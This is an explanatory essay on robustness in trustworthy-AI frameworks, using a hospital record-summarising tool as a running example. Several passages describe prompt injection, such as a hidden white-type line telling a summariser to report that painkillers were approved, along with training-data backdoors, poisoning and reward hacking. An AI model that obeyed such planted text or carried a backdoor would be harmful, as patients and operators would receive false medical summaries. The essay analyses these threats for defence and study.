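# Robustness to attacks and internal failures as a requirement of trustworthy AI, and how reliability should be communicated

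## What the robustness requirement covers

Governments, standards bodies and researchers call an AI system trustworthy when people have good grounds to rely on it. Most definitions include robustness, which means that a system should keep working, or at least fail safely, both when somebody attacks it and when something goes wrong without an attack. Most also expect developers to tell users honestly how well a system works and where it stops working, because users such as hospitals and banks can only plan for failures they know about.

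### The European guidelines and their relatives

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) describe the requirement in some detail. Fifty-two independent experts, brought together by the Commission in June 2018, wrote the guidelines. Their first version, the High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), listed robustness and safety as two of ten requirements. After a consultation that drew more than 500 comments, the final text listed seven, including "technical robustness and safety" as a single requirement.

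The robustness requirement has four parts in PANELFIT, a set of guidelines that ties it to EU data protection law. The first is resilience to attack, which means that developers work out how someone could attack the system, including through its data or physical infrastructure, and then protect it. The second is a fallback plan, which gives the system something safe to switch to when something goes wrong, such as a simpler procedure or a pause until a human operator approves the next step. PANELFIT's *Checklist*, adapted from the expert group's 2019 questions, includes a box for a plan that copes with "adversarial attacks or other unexpected situations", so one plan has to cover both. The third part is accuracy, for which developers determine how accurate the system needs to be for its intended use, how to measure that, and what harm a wrong output would do. The fourth part pairs reliability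 with reproducibility, which means that a test gives nearly the same result when someone repeats it with the same input and method.

The request for honest description appears under transparency. Developers should inform people of a system's capabilities and limitations so that, according to the 2018 draft, customers and employees can set realistic expectations. The reliability part of the PANELFIT checklist has its own item on communication, which calls for ways "to assure (end-)users of the system's reliability". This wording is unfortunate because a developer could satisfy it with a slogan.

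The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI)* (2020) turns the guidelines into questions for organisations to answer about their own systems. These include whether the organisation has attacked its system as a test, tested fallback plans for errors "of whatever origin", and told users about limitations such as error rates. Answering is voluntary, and the group guarantees nothing to organisations that answer well. Binding duties came later, with the EU AI Act. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, covers robustness much more briefly in *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*. Under this principle, systems should function appropriately "in conditions of normal use, foreseeable use or misuse, or other adverse conditions", and people should be able to override, repair or retire a system that misbehaves.

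Frameworks differ on whether robustness includes resistance to attacks. *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher and colleagues, 2024) reviews 183 publications and identifies six requirements. One of them, "robustness and accuracy", concerns performance in unexpected circumstances, while another, "privacy and security", covers malicious attacks on models. An organisation working from this list could easily assign the two to different departments.

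### From fault to failure

Much of the vocabulary comes from engineers who built computers that had to keep working despite their own defects. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) sets out the chain of events that leads from a defect to a visible breakdown.

A hospital might use a tool built on a language model to condense each patient's record (doctors' entries, laboratory results, scanned letters from other clinics) into half a page for the ward doctor to read before the round. One day a clinic changes its software, and its letters start to print dates with the month first. The tool's import program still reads the day first, so it records a letter of 3 April, printed as 04/03, as 4 March. The hospital had stopped this patient's blood thinner on 25 March, and the clinic's letter restarted it. With the wrong date, the restart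 seems to come before the stop, and the doctor reads in the summary that the patient takes no blood thinner.

The changed date format is a **fault**, a defect or disturbance inside or outside the system that can cause it to go wrong. The misdated entry in the tool's timeline is an **error**, a wrong internal state or intermediate result that a fault produces and that may or may not reach the output. The false line in the summary is a **failure**, which occurs when the system's delivered behaviour differs from what it should be.

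Many faults and errors never cause a failure. A fault can lie dormant for some inputs. If the import program tries the other order whenever the first gives an impossible month, it correctly reads every letter dated the 13th or later, as well as those whose day and month are the same number, such as 5 May. The fault then causes errors only for letters dated on the other 132 days of the year. Avižienis and colleagues point out that an error may not cause a failure either, because the system may never need the part of its state that holds the error, may overwrite it, or may have some redundancy that catches it. A wrong date on a letter about a sprained ankle will probably never matter, and a tool that compares its medicine list with the pharmacy's would expose the contradiction about the blood thinner. A week without failures on the ward is therefore weak evidence that the tool has few faults.

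The chain also repeats from one component to the next. When the import program outputs a wrong date, that failure is a fault for the language model. When the tool produces a wrong summary, that failure is a fault in the larger system of the ward, where a nurse who remembers the patient may still catch the mistake.

A system can meet its written specification and still let its users down, so somebody may have to judge afterwards whether it failed. This matters more for a summariser than for, say, a payroll program. For example, somebody may have to decide whether leaving out a mild reaction to penicillin from 1998 counts as a failure. No specification will settle all such questions, so any count of failures depends on how people answer them.

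### Reliability, robustness and resilience

**Reliability** is the probability that a system does its job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Suppose that each summary has a probability *p* of being seriously wrong, independently of the others. The reliability over *n* summaries is then

(1 − *p*)^*n*

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and fifty summaries a day, the ward has about a 95% chance of a day without a failure, but only about a 22% chance of a 30-day month without one. These figures depend heavily on the assumption that failures are independent. The date fault would break that assumption by spoiling a whole batch of summaries at once, all for patients of the same clinic. A figure from the months before the clinic changed its software would not reflect this fault, so the stated conditions are part of the reliability claim.

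The High-Level Expert Group on AI uses "reliable" more loosely in its glossary, for a system that behaves as expected "even for novel inputs". That is closer to **robustness**, which is how well performance holds when inputs or surroundings differ, by accident or by design, from what the developers expected. Suppose the tool lists current medicines correctly in 98 of 100 typed records and in 85 of 100 faxed ones. The 13-point drop measures its robustness to faxes, but not to month-first dates or forged letters. Engineers and policymakers also differ over the scope of "robustness". Avižienis and colleagues limit it to faults from outside the system, whereas the OECD counts the ability to withstand any adverse conditions, including digital security risks.

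**Resilience** is the ability to keep working, or to degrade safely and recover, when faults or attacks occur. A resilient version of the tool would detect that one clinic's dates had stopped making sense, leave out that clinic's letters with a clear warning, print the medicine list straight from the pharmacy system, and return to full summaries after the repair. The glossary kept by NIST, the US standards institute, has several similar definitions. One covers deliberate attacks, accidents and natural incidents, while another mentions only attacks. A draft standard from ISO/IEC (2024), the international standards bodies, notes that people's requirements for a system can be different under adversity than on a normal day. For example, during an outage the ward can manage without the half-page summary, but it still needs the medicine list.

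### Two questions inside one distinction

Problems can be classified by whether the cause lies inside or outside the system, and by whether anyone intended harm. Avižienis and colleagues treat these as separate headings in a much larger classification of faults. People often combine the two by sorting problems into external attacks and internal failures. For the hospital tool, separating them gives four cases.

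| | Somebody intended harm | Nobody intended harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Cause outside the tool** | An outsider plants an instruction in a letter | A scan comes through garbled, or a clinic changes its record format |
| **Cause inside the tool** | Somebody inserts a backdoor during training | The model produces a diagnosis that appears nowhere in the notes |

The planted instruction is an example of **prompt injection**, in which someone tries to make a language model act against its user or operator by hiding instructions in material it reads. A patient who wants stronger painkillers might send the hospital a letter with a line in tiny white type telling any summarising program to report that a specialist has approved them. The model receives this line with the rest of the text, although the doctor never sees it.

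A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker builds into a system. Someone with access to the training data could add notes in which an odd phrase always appears with a clean bill of health. The model would learn the link, work normally for months, and then omit a patient's serious conditions from the summary when the phrase appears. The High-Level Expert Group on AI describes backdoors as a kind of data poisoning (tampering with training data) that does not aim to change the system's general behaviour. An ordinary accuracy test could therefore miss one. Although a backdoor begins as a deliberate attack, the fault is already inside the model by the time the tool reaches the ward.

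A garbled scan is an accidental error. For example, a fax loses a decimal point, so 2.5 mg becomes 25 mg, and the tool repeats the mistake. The expert group suggested automatic checks on input data for this kind of problem, giving badly recorded health records as an example. In the last case, the notes are complete, legible and correct, and no one has tampered with anything, but the summary wrongly lists diabetes.

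"External attack" describes the planted instruction and "internal failure" describes the invented diagnosis, but neither phrase describes the backdoor or the garbled scan. A hospital with one team for hackers and another for the model's mistakes may have nobody watching for these problems. It is safer to define an **attack** as any deliberate attempt by a person or program to make the system fail or misbehave, which includes the backdoor, and an **internal failure** as one that no attacker caused and that originates in the system's own model, data, code or hardware.

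Even then, the table's categories are not always distinct. Whether a cause is internal or external depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. If a hospital counts the scanner as part of the tool, a garbled scan is an internal failure. It may also be impossible to tell intent from the text. A consultant can write "ignore the earlier medication list" to a colleague in good faith, and the sentence may change the model's output exactly as an attacker's would.

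### Why an attack needs a weakness inside

An attack normally succeeds only if the tool has a **vulnerability**, an internal weakness that the attack can use. Avižienis and colleagues use the word more broadly, for any internal fault that lets an external fault, even an accidental one, do harm. They first say that an internal fault of this kind is necessary for an external one to cause an error, and later soften this to "usually". The line in white type works because the language model has no dependable way to separate text to summarise from instructions to follow. Given the same letter, a tool without that weakness would at worst mention a strange sentence in its summary.

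Vulnerabilities often arise without malicious intent. In conventional software, the typical vulnerability is a programmer's mistake, such as a missing check on how much data a program accepts. Designers also knowingly leave some vulnerabilities open to save money or make a system easier to use. For example, the hospital could block most planted instructions by refusing every letter from outside, but this would exclude much of what its doctors want summarised.

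A successful attack thus has both an external cause, the attacker, and an internal one, the weakness, and an inquiry can truthfully blame either. Internal failures can also happen without an attacker, as the invented diagnosis did. One repair won't necessarily fix both kinds of problem. A check that flags a dose of 25 mg where 2.5 mg is usual will stop the garbled fax and a forger who writes 25 mg on purpose, but a forger who knows about the check will write 4 mg to get past it.

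People can agree on these definitions and still disagree about how attacks and failures are related. On one view, they are separate problems that need their own tests and specialists, because an attacker searches for inputs that do damage and an accident involves no such search. On a second view, they are parts of one engineering requirement, because the doctor needs a correct summary whatever the threat, and finding weaknesses, containing errors and recovering take largely the same work in both cases. On a third view, which concerns models that learn from data, attacks and ordinary mistakes share a cause in what the model has learned. People who hold these views disagree about what tests for attacks and tests for internal failures can show, and about whether the distinction still applies to AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text. They also disagree about what the law should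 require and what developers should tell people about reliability.

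## The case for treating attacks and failures separately

### How an attacker changes the odds

The argument for treating attacks and failures separately starts with how a harmful input reaches the system. Suppose a rare combination of an abbreviation and a dose makes the hospital's summariser leave out a patient's allergies, and this combination occurs by chance in one record in a million. At fifty summaries a day, the ward would meet it about once in 55 years. Somebody who has discovered the combination can write it into a letter and make the tool fail every time. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) draws the same contrast between a one-in-a-million accident and an attacker who can cause it deliberately.

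The two kinds of risk also need different sums. If *P*(*x*) is the probability that an input *x* arrives by chance, and *L*(*x*) is the harm the system does when it receives *x*, then the expected harm from accidents is

Σ *P*(*x*) · *L*(*x*), added up over all inputs.

For an attacker who can send any input in a set *A*, the harm to plan for is

max *L*(*x*), taken over the inputs in *A*.

*P* does not appear in the second formula. A hospital can use a year of checked summaries to estimate *P* and predict much about next year's accidents, but those records give it almost no information about an attack. For that, it needs people to search *A* for the worst input, and to search again after each repair. According to Qi and colleagues, accidental risks stay fairly stable once identified, apart from rare surprises, whereas attackers keep changing their methods. The forger who writes 4 mg to get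 past a dose check is an example of such a change.

The same defence can therefore pass one kind of test and fail the other. Security researchers largely dismiss a defence once a single adaptive attack (one designed with knowledge of that defence) defeats it. Yet Qi and colleagues cite earlier work on image recognition in which a defence that attackers had beaten still made the model noticeably better at handling ordinary image disturbances. A hospital that heard only about the successful attack might discard a defence that helps with bad faxes, or, if it heard only about the improvement, might trust the defence against forgers.

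Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, illustrate the point with an example from computer networks. Alice sends Bob a message that noise on the line may corrupt. She adds a checksum, a short number computed from the message by a public formula, and Bob repeats the calculation to see whether the numbers match. The checksum catches noise, but Eve can alter the message on purpose and compute a new checksum to match. To detect her changes, Alice needs a message authentication code, which depends on a secret key that only she and Bob hold. The example supports treating attacks and failures separately a little less than Lin and colleagues suggest, because the authentication code would also catch noise.

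### Separate teams and separate rules

Older industries often separate work on preventing failures from work on preventing attacks. Qi and colleagues describe how aviation safety rules cover the condition of aircraft and the procedures for flying them, while security covers passenger screening and cockpit doors. Safety work can also be easier to discuss publicly than security work. When the United States considered helping other countries protect their nuclear weapons, it found safety technology easier to share, because details of its security measures could expose weaknesses in its own systems.

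Medical devices provide better evidence that attacks need their own rule. Manufacturers in the United States already had to manage safety risks, but the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and Congress added a legal requirement in 2022. A general duty to make devices safe had apparently not been enough. Such a duty may also fall short for language models. Qi and colleagues searched one developer's 2023 model report and found "safety" 299 times and "security" five times, with none of the five referring to the security of AI. Word counts are a crude measure, but these fit their complaint that such reports seldom discuss attacks systematically.

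Legal responsibility may differ too. A company that releases a model with no safeguards could be liable under US law if the model's failure harms somebody. If the company followed best practice and a user deliberately bypassed the safeguards, a court might decide that the user's act broke the causal link between the company and the harm. Qi and colleagues call this area of law murky, partly because the industry has no settled practice for stopping such attacks, so courts have little basis for judging a developer's precautions.

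*Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020), a study from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, compared 36 documents setting out ethical principles and found the theme "safety and security" in 81% of them. In the study, safety generally refers to a system's proper internal functioning and the avoidance of unintended harm, while security refers to external threats. These definitions again combine cause and intent, so backdoors and garbled faxes don't clearly fit either one. The 81% figure counts safety and security as a single theme, so it doesn't show how many of the documents distinguish them. The EU AI Act covers errors and attacks in separate paragraphs of one article.

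### The Microsoft and Harvard taxonomy

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) sorts failures by intent. The researchers, from Microsoft and Harvard, wanted to give software developers, incident responders, lawyers and policymakers a shared vocabulary. They had noticed that developers and lawyers tended to translate every machine-learning failure into a familiar software attack, such as data theft.

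They call a failure intentional when an active adversary tries to subvert the system to get a wrong result, infer private training data or steal the underlying algorithm. A failure is unintentional when the system produces "a formally correct but completely unsafe outcome". Their taxonomy lists eleven intentional failures and six unintentional ones. They also judged whether each attack breaks the traditional technical rules on access and authorisation.

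| Group | Entries |
|---|---|
| Intentional, no conventional access rule broken (7) | Altering an input; poisoning training data; recovering private features from a model (model inversion); finding out whether a record was in the training data (membership inference); stealing a model; reprogramming a model for another task; adversarial examples made as physical objects |
| Intentional, access rule broken (4) | A malicious provider recovering a customer's training data; tampering with a model that others download; a backdoor; exploiting an ordinary software bug |
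| Unintentional (6) | Reward hacking; side effects; distributional shift; natural adversarial examples; common corruption; incomplete testing |

One research team poisoned the training data of a model that predicts a patient's dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the recommended dose by about 75% for half of the patients. To steal a model, an attacker sends it many queries and builds a copy from the answers. Researchers used this method to copy a model that rated people's credit risk, with 1,150 queries in under ten minutes. The taxonomy's example of a backdoor is a classifier for US street signs that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign only when the stop sign has a particular sticker on it.

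Several of the unintentional failures concern reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward. A side effect is damage the program does while pursuing its goal. For example, a robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase in its path. Distributional shift occurs when the program's surroundings differ from those in training. Researchers trained two programs to reach a goal in a simulated world without touching lava, but when they moved the lava slightly, the programs no longer avoided it. Common corruptions are ordinary changes to a picture, such as fog, noise or altered brightness.

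### Attacks without a break-in

In seven of the eleven cases, the attacker behaves much like a customer. A person stealing a model may have an account and ask questions the service is meant to answer. Someone who hides an instruction in a letter to the hospital has used only the post. Siva Kumar and colleagues write cautiously that in such attacks "it feels like the attacker is not misusing the system" in a technological sense.

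This matters for the law because statutes against hacking, including the main US federal one, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, commonly depend on unauthorised access. If the attacker was allowed to send the query, a prosecutor may struggle to use such a law, and the victim may have to rely on a contract or another offence, such as fraud. Even the four attacks in the other group are less clear than the table suggests. A provider's contract may permit the access through which it recovers a customer's data, and tampering with a public collection of models may not fit existing law well. Siva Kumar and colleagues ask, but do not answer, whether the 1986 Act could punish the person who tampers, whether the site that hosts the model has failed in a duty of care, and whether a developer who innocently used the model must pay for the damage.

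Incident responders also have difficulty recognizing attacks on machine learning. After a conventional break-in, they can look for a stolen password or an account with privileges it should not have. But Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) warn in *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, a guide for Microsoft's engineers, that many attacks on machine learning begin with legitimate access. Some attackers can even rehearse elsewhere, where the owner sees no suspicious traffic. The guide recommends alerts based on the model's results, for example when several classifiers disagree strongly about inputs from one user.

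### What Microsoft did with it

Before publication, the authors tried the taxonomy with teams across Microsoft, 23 external partners, standards bodies and governments. They report that Microsoft then changed its software development process company-wide. Engineers building machine-learning systems received a threat model (a statement of what attackers want, know and can do) to work through before release, and incident responders received a standard way to classify vulnerabilities in such systems. This is the company's own account, and it includes no figures on whether engineers found more weaknesses or dealt with incidents faster.

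Both tools concern attacks. The triage guide by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) notes that the taxonomy also covers accidents, but it "focuses entirely on intentional/malicious behaviors". Microsoft may well have handled accidents through other procedures, but only the attack half of a taxonomy meant to bring the two kinds of failure together went into security practice. Intent also did not determine which team should respond. The threat-modelling guide assigns membership inference, one of the listed attacks, to the privacy team on the ground that it is not a security issue.

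Microsoft has revised its approach several times since. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (Microsoft, 2023) announced new categories for rating weaknesses, *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (Microsoft, 2025) introduced a list of failure modes for agents, and Microsoft (2026) described a further extension of its development process to security problems specific to AI. Microsoft's current severity scheme rates a security weakness mainly by its impact. Prompt injection is critical if it lets an attacker take another user's data without that user doing anything, and one level lower if the user has to click. Harmful content has a separate list, which covers "system malfunctions or malicious use" and has no severity ratings. Most of its categories describe the content without specifying whether anybody meant harm, but the ones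 for false information and elections refer to an intent to mislead.

### Where the distinction becomes unclear

The person who first notices an incident usually sees only a bad result. When a summary omits a blood thinner, the ward doctor can't tell whether the cause was a misread date or a forged letter. A taxonomy by Siva Kumar and colleagues gives an example from Caffe, a software framework with a public collection of image models. One model's hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file, did not match the one its authors had published. The taxonomy treats the mismatch as a sign of tampering, and it may have been, but the same mismatch would occur if an author uploaded a corrected version and forgot to update the published hash.

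Even after an investigation, people may disagree about whether an incident was an attack or a failure. Tay was a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations with Twitter users until those conversations made its replies offensive. Siva Kumar and colleagues classify this as poisoning, which is a type of attack. Qi and colleagues cite Tay as a borderline case, because casual users sometimes feed a system hostile inputs out of curiosity or for amusement. Some of Tay's users presumably wanted to ruin it and others wanted to make their friends laugh, but the bot could have learned the same behavior from both.

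The 2019 definition of an unintentional failure causes a different problem. "Formally correct" fits the robot and the vase, since the robot did what it was rewarded for. It does not fit a model that misreads a foggy picture, because the model's output is wrong, yet common corruption is on the list of unintentional failures. Perhaps the phrase only means that the program ran as its programmers wrote it. The foggy picture would then qualify, and so would the hospital's date fault and practically every other software bug. A damaged memory chip that changes a dose would still fit neither definition, because no adversary was involved and the program did not run as written. Engineers of dependable computers had included hardware faults in their classification fifteen years earlier. Calling a failure unintentional whenever no attacker caused it would close the gap without weakening the case for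 separation.

Overlap in research is harder to handle. The taxonomy counts natural adversarial examples as unintentional because nobody has altered the input. Yet researchers find them by searching ordinary inputs for ones the model gets wrong, and an attacker could run the same search and submit the results. In the reference entry *Safety and Robustness*, Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguish security from safety by the presence of malicious intent, but concede that AI research has blurred this distinction, especially in work on adversarial attacks and data poisoning.

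The two kinds of work also affect each other. Qi and colleagues class training language models to refuse harmful requests as safety work, but a determined user will try to get round the refusals, so somebody also has to secure them against attack. Training a model on adversarial examples can make it less accurate on ordinary inputs, and a security team that measured only successful attacks would not notice. Qi and colleagues conclude that organisations should manage the two risks together, as do Lin and colleagues, who argue for clear definitions. Both argue mainly for separate tests and expertise within a shared plan.

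A defender of the distinction can reply that responders need a label before they know the truth. Within the first hour, the hospital has to decide whether to preserve the suspicious letter and block its sender, or to withdraw the latest software update. Mistaking an attack for an accident lets the attacker carry on, while the opposite mistake loses some hours and may offend an innocent clinic. Staff can therefore reasonably write "suspected attack" on a serious incident from which somebody could have gained, and change the label when better evidence arrives. The reply works as long as people do revise the label, and the first team to receive the case doesn't keep the case just because of the original label.

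## The case for one requirement covering both

A doctor who reads that a patient takes no blood thinner needs the record to be right, whether the risk comes from a clinic's new date format or from a forger. Engineers who build dependable computers start from this need. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to avoid failures "that are more frequent and more severe than is acceptable", whatever their cause. People decide what is acceptable, and sometimes they change it. The first specification for a new American air traffic control system allowed three seconds of complete outage a year, but a new contract in 1994 allowed five minutes.

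Two groups of specialists moved towards this view separately. Dependability engineers had studied only faults without malice, and came to see that these were only part of the problem. Security specialists had concentrated on confidentiality (keeping information from people who should not have it), and realised that they also had to protect availability (the system is ready when people need it) and integrity (nobody alters it improperly), which dependability engineers already cared about. If the summariser is down all morning, the ward has lost availability, whether a criminal or a burst pipe caused it.

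### Malice as one property of a fault

Avižienis and colleagues classify faults under eight headings with two options each. That gives 256 combinations, but many are impossible because, for example, lightning has no motive. They consider 31 likely. The four hospital cases earlier used only two headings, the system boundary and the objective. The table applies all eight to an instruction planted in a letter and to a clinic's change of date format.

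| Heading | Options | Planted instruction | New date format |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it arises | Development or use | Use | Use |
| System boundary | Internal or external | External | External |
| Cause | Natural or human-made | Human-made | Human-made |
| Dimension | Hardware or software | Software | Software |
| Persistence | Permanent or transient | Permanent, until someone removes the letter | Permanent, until someone adapts the import program |
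| Objective | Malicious or not | Malicious | Not malicious |
| Intent | Deliberate or not | Does not apply | Deliberate, since the clinic chose the format without foreseeing the harm |
| Capability | Accident or incompetence | Does not apply | Accident |

The two faults match under the first five headings. They differ in objective, and the last two headings apply only to human faults without malice. Both faults reach the tool in a letter, so the hospital needs to check incoming letters in either case. Avižienis and colleagues similarly compare an intruder with a physical disturbance that gets into a computer because the hardware lacks shielding. One of their examples is an attacker who heats a memory chip with a hairdryer to cause errors that let the attacker bypass the software's security. Memory that detects its own errors would help against both this attack and accidental overheating from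 a broken fan.

Counting headings doesn't show how much each one matters, however. Malice is only one of the eight headings, but an attacker can guarantee a failure that would have a one-in-a-million chance of happening by accident.

### Four kinds of work

Avižienis and colleagues name four means of making a system dependable, and most of the work serves against attacks as well as accidents.

**Fault prevention** keeps faults out of the system. The hospital can ask clinics to write the month as a word, and the developer can limit who may change the training data. That limit stops both a saboteur from inserting a backdoor and a well-meaning trainee from pasting in the wrong column.

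**Fault tolerance** avoids a failure even though a fault is present. The system has to detect the error and recover from it. If the tool's medicine list contradicts the pharmacy's, the tool can return to the last summary that passed the check (rollback) or switch to a reduced mode that prints only the pharmacy's list (rollforward). It can also run several models and use the majority's answer (compensation), provided that most of them don't make the same mistake. Identical copies protect against a broken chip but not against a design flaw, which requires versions built in different ways by different teams. Researchers have proposed the same kind of diversity among servers to withstand intruders. A majority vote can also hide trouble. If one of three models starts to fail, the summaries stay correct until a second one fails too, so someone has to count the outvoted answers.

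**Fault removal** means finding and correcting faults. Testers give the summariser ordinary records and hostile letters, and developers work out why it fails and repair it. The testers then repeat the earlier tests, because a repair can introduce a new fault. For example, training against attacks can reduce accuracy.

**Fault forecasting** estimates how many faults remain, how often they will cause failures and how much harm they will do. For example, pharmacists could check 1,000 summaries, rank the mistakes by severity and estimate next year's total. The case for a single requirement is weakest here because engineers usually build such forecasts for non-malicious faults, and Avižienis and colleagues could cite only attempts to forecast attacks.

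### Inside and outside in the international standards

ISO and IEC instead list robustness and fault tolerance as separate parts of reliability in their 2022 draft quality model for AI. The draft defines robustness as the degree to which a system maintains its performance "under any circumstances", including hostile inputs and outside interference. An older standard defines fault tolerance as the degree to which a system works as intended despite hardware or software faults. Wang, Ai and colleagues (2024) compare these definitions in *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* and conclude that robustness mainly concerns disturbances from outside the system, while fault tolerance concerns problems inside it. But "any circumstances" seems to include a broken chip, so this distinction depends more on how people use the terms than on the wording of the definitions.

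Whether a problem concerns robustness depends on where it arises, regardless of whether it was deliberate. A forged letter and a garbled fax therefore both concern robustness, which fits the view that one requirement should cover attacks and accidents. However, a German standard separates the two, using "adversarial robustness" for deliberate attacks and "corruption robustness" for natural disturbances.

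In machine learning, it is hard to say what counts as inside the system. Suppose the summariser reads faxes badly because its developers trained it almost entirely on typed records. This is a robustness problem because the fax comes from outside, but it is also a fault-tolerance problem because the gap in the training data is a defect in something the developers built. Wang and colleagues suggest treating data as a component of the system, with the quality of training data falling under fault tolerance and the data met in use under robustness, but the fax failure still involves both. Other researchers they cite also count a model's own errors, or disturbances in the learning program, as matters of robustness. The standards also differ on which term is broader, with the 2022 draft making robustness part of reliability and two other ISO/IEC documents making reliability part of robustness. Wang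 and colleagues leave the question to further research. In the meantime, a hospital that writes "robust" into a contract should list the disturbances it has in mind.

### Guarding a component that nobody fully understands

Bloomfield and Rushby apply this engineering tradition to AI in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025). They use "dependable" to cover safety, security and reliability, and remark in a footnote that the strict difference between security and dependability does not matter for their purposes.

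The main concern is systems whose failures must be extremely rare. An airliner's critical systems, for instance, must not fail catastrophically more than about once in a billion hours. Testing alone cannot show that a system meets this limit, because it would take more than a century even with 1,000 copies running continuously. Testers would also have to assume that the future will resemble the past, and a new attack can make that assumption false.

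Classical assurance therefore also relies on understanding the design. Engineers list the hazards, write requirements that remove or reduce them, and specify a system. They then check that the specification meets the requirements, that the program matches the specification, and that anything extra in the program does no harm. If these checks give good reason to believe the system has few or no faults, a feasible amount of testing can provide the remaining confidence.

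A learned component doesn't allow such checks. Its developers choose the examples and the training method, but the training process sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the component does. Developers also often can't follow how the model reaches a decision, so they can't guarantee that it will behave as intended in every situation. Schnitzer, Kilian and colleagues draw the same conclusion in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), whose case study is a driverless regional train. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that researchers have begun to link groups of artificial neurons to recognisable concepts, but they think this is still some way from the understanding needed for assurance.

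Their response is to trust the learned parts as little as possible and surround them with simpler ones. In one of their stronger designs, a self-driving car would work like this:

1. Two perception systems, built in different ways, use machine learning to identify what is around the car. Both contribute to one shared picture.
2. A planner, which also uses machine learning, chooses what the car should do.
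3. An action guard, written as conventional software, checks the plan against the shared picture and can overrule it.
4. A backup guard, also conventional, has its own simple view of the road, for example from radar, and brakes when a collision is close.

The strong assurance comes from the backup guard, because the action guard will approve a fatal plan if the shared picture has no pedestrian in it. In 2018, an Uber test car in Arizona killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across its path. Over the last 5.6 seconds, the car's software classified her at various times as a vehicle, a bicycle, "other" and unknown, and it never established where she was heading.

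The learned layers and the action guard are still useful because they reduce how often the backup has to brake hard. Nuclear power stations are similarly layered, with a control system that runs the plant, a limitation system that intervenes to keep it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system that stops it if those fail. Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest giving a car several backup guards for different conditions, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways.

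In the hospital, a conventional program could act as a guard by checking the model's output against the pharmacy's list. It would catch a missing blood thinner whether the model had misread a date, made something up or followed a planted instruction. This is probably the best practical argument for a single requirement, since the guard can catch the error without identifying its cause.

But the guard can't check everything. If a planted instruction makes the tool report that a specialist has approved stronger painkillers, the pharmacy may have no record to check the claim against. A program that checked it would have to read the letters itself, and Bloomfield and Rushby concede that guards for language models may need machine learning of their own. An attacker can also attack the guard by forging an entry in the pharmacy's records.

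Diversity has limits too. Two perception systems that each fail once in 10,000 cases will fail together once in 100 million only if their failures are independent. Bloomfield and Rushby call it simplistic to multiply the rates this way, because some scenes are hard for any system to interpret and no feasible test can establish full independence. An attacker will also look for inputs that defeat both systems.

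### Four places to look for a failure

After a failure, somebody has to find the part that needs repair. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort failures by where they arise. They distinguish four levels:

- technical components, such as a model or a search tool
- the operational loop, in which a system gathers information, decides, acts and checks the result
- agentic conduct, which concerns whether the system's actions stay within its authority
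- the network and its governance, meaning how several systems, and the people responsible for them, work together.

One of their examples is a maintenance assistant that retrieves a superseded procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it and does the wrong repair. No single part seems to have failed on its own. The four levels can be used to find possible causes. At the component level, the search tool ranked an old document first. In the operational loop, no step checked the revision date. There would also be a failure of conduct if the assistant had ordered parts without the required approval, and of governance if the company had never made anybody responsible for withdrawing old procedures.

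If a saboteur put the old procedure back into the library, the investigators would look in the same four places and find much the same repairs. Pan and colleagues also group some attacks with accidents. Their list of failure modes has a single entry for "memory poisoning", in which an attacker plants false information in a system's memory, and "zombie memory", in which outdated information lingers there. The same controls apply to both, including filtering what enters the memory and expiring old entries.

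A check on revision dates won't stop a saboteur who also changes the date, so investigators still need to ask whether anybody intended the failure. Pan and colleagues also illustrate the proposed scheme with cases but don't test whether engineers who use it find causes faster.

### A claim about a stated attacker

People who want separate requirements can object that a failure rate is only informative if the environment is stable. Engineers can use last year's rate to predict next year's accidents, but not what an attacker will send.

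A dependability engineer can reply that no system is dependable against everything. According to Avižienis and colleagues, a specification should state how often and how badly a system may fail, given particular classes of faults and a particular environment. Some aerospace specifications also list faults that the craft must survive, however improbable they are. "Fail-operational, fail-safe" means that the craft keeps working after one failure and remains safe after a second. A hospital can set a similar requirement for its summariser without estimating how often it will be attacked: an outsider who can send any letter, but cannot alter the pharmacy's records, must not be able to change the printed medicine list.

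For some learned models, engineers can write such a claim as a formula. An image classifier *F* is locally robust at an image *x* if

*F*(*x*′) = *F*(*x*) for every image *x*′ with ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ ≤ *δ*.

Here *x*′ is an altered version of the image, ‖*x*′ − *x*‖ measures the size of the alteration, and *δ* is the largest alteration the claim allows. In a similar example from Wang and colleagues, a classifier should still recognise a car when the picture is rotated by up to five degrees. The claim covers every alteration within the limit, so it holds whether the camera's mount slipped or somebody twisted the camera on purpose. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that methods for guaranteeing this kind of robustness have so far worked only for relatively simple systems.

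Without a proof of robustness, engineers can test a system against a specified attacker. Pan and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers attacked an image classifier with two known methods at chosen strengths. The researchers counted each image mislabelled under these attacks as a failure, and tracked how the classifier's accuracy fell and recovered as they retrained it. The results support claims only about those methods at those strengths.

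The objection also applies to some accidents. The date fault, for instance, made earlier failure rates obsolete without any attacker. Avižienis and colleagues write that engineers had no accepted basis for calculating the probability of either accidental design faults or intentional attacks.

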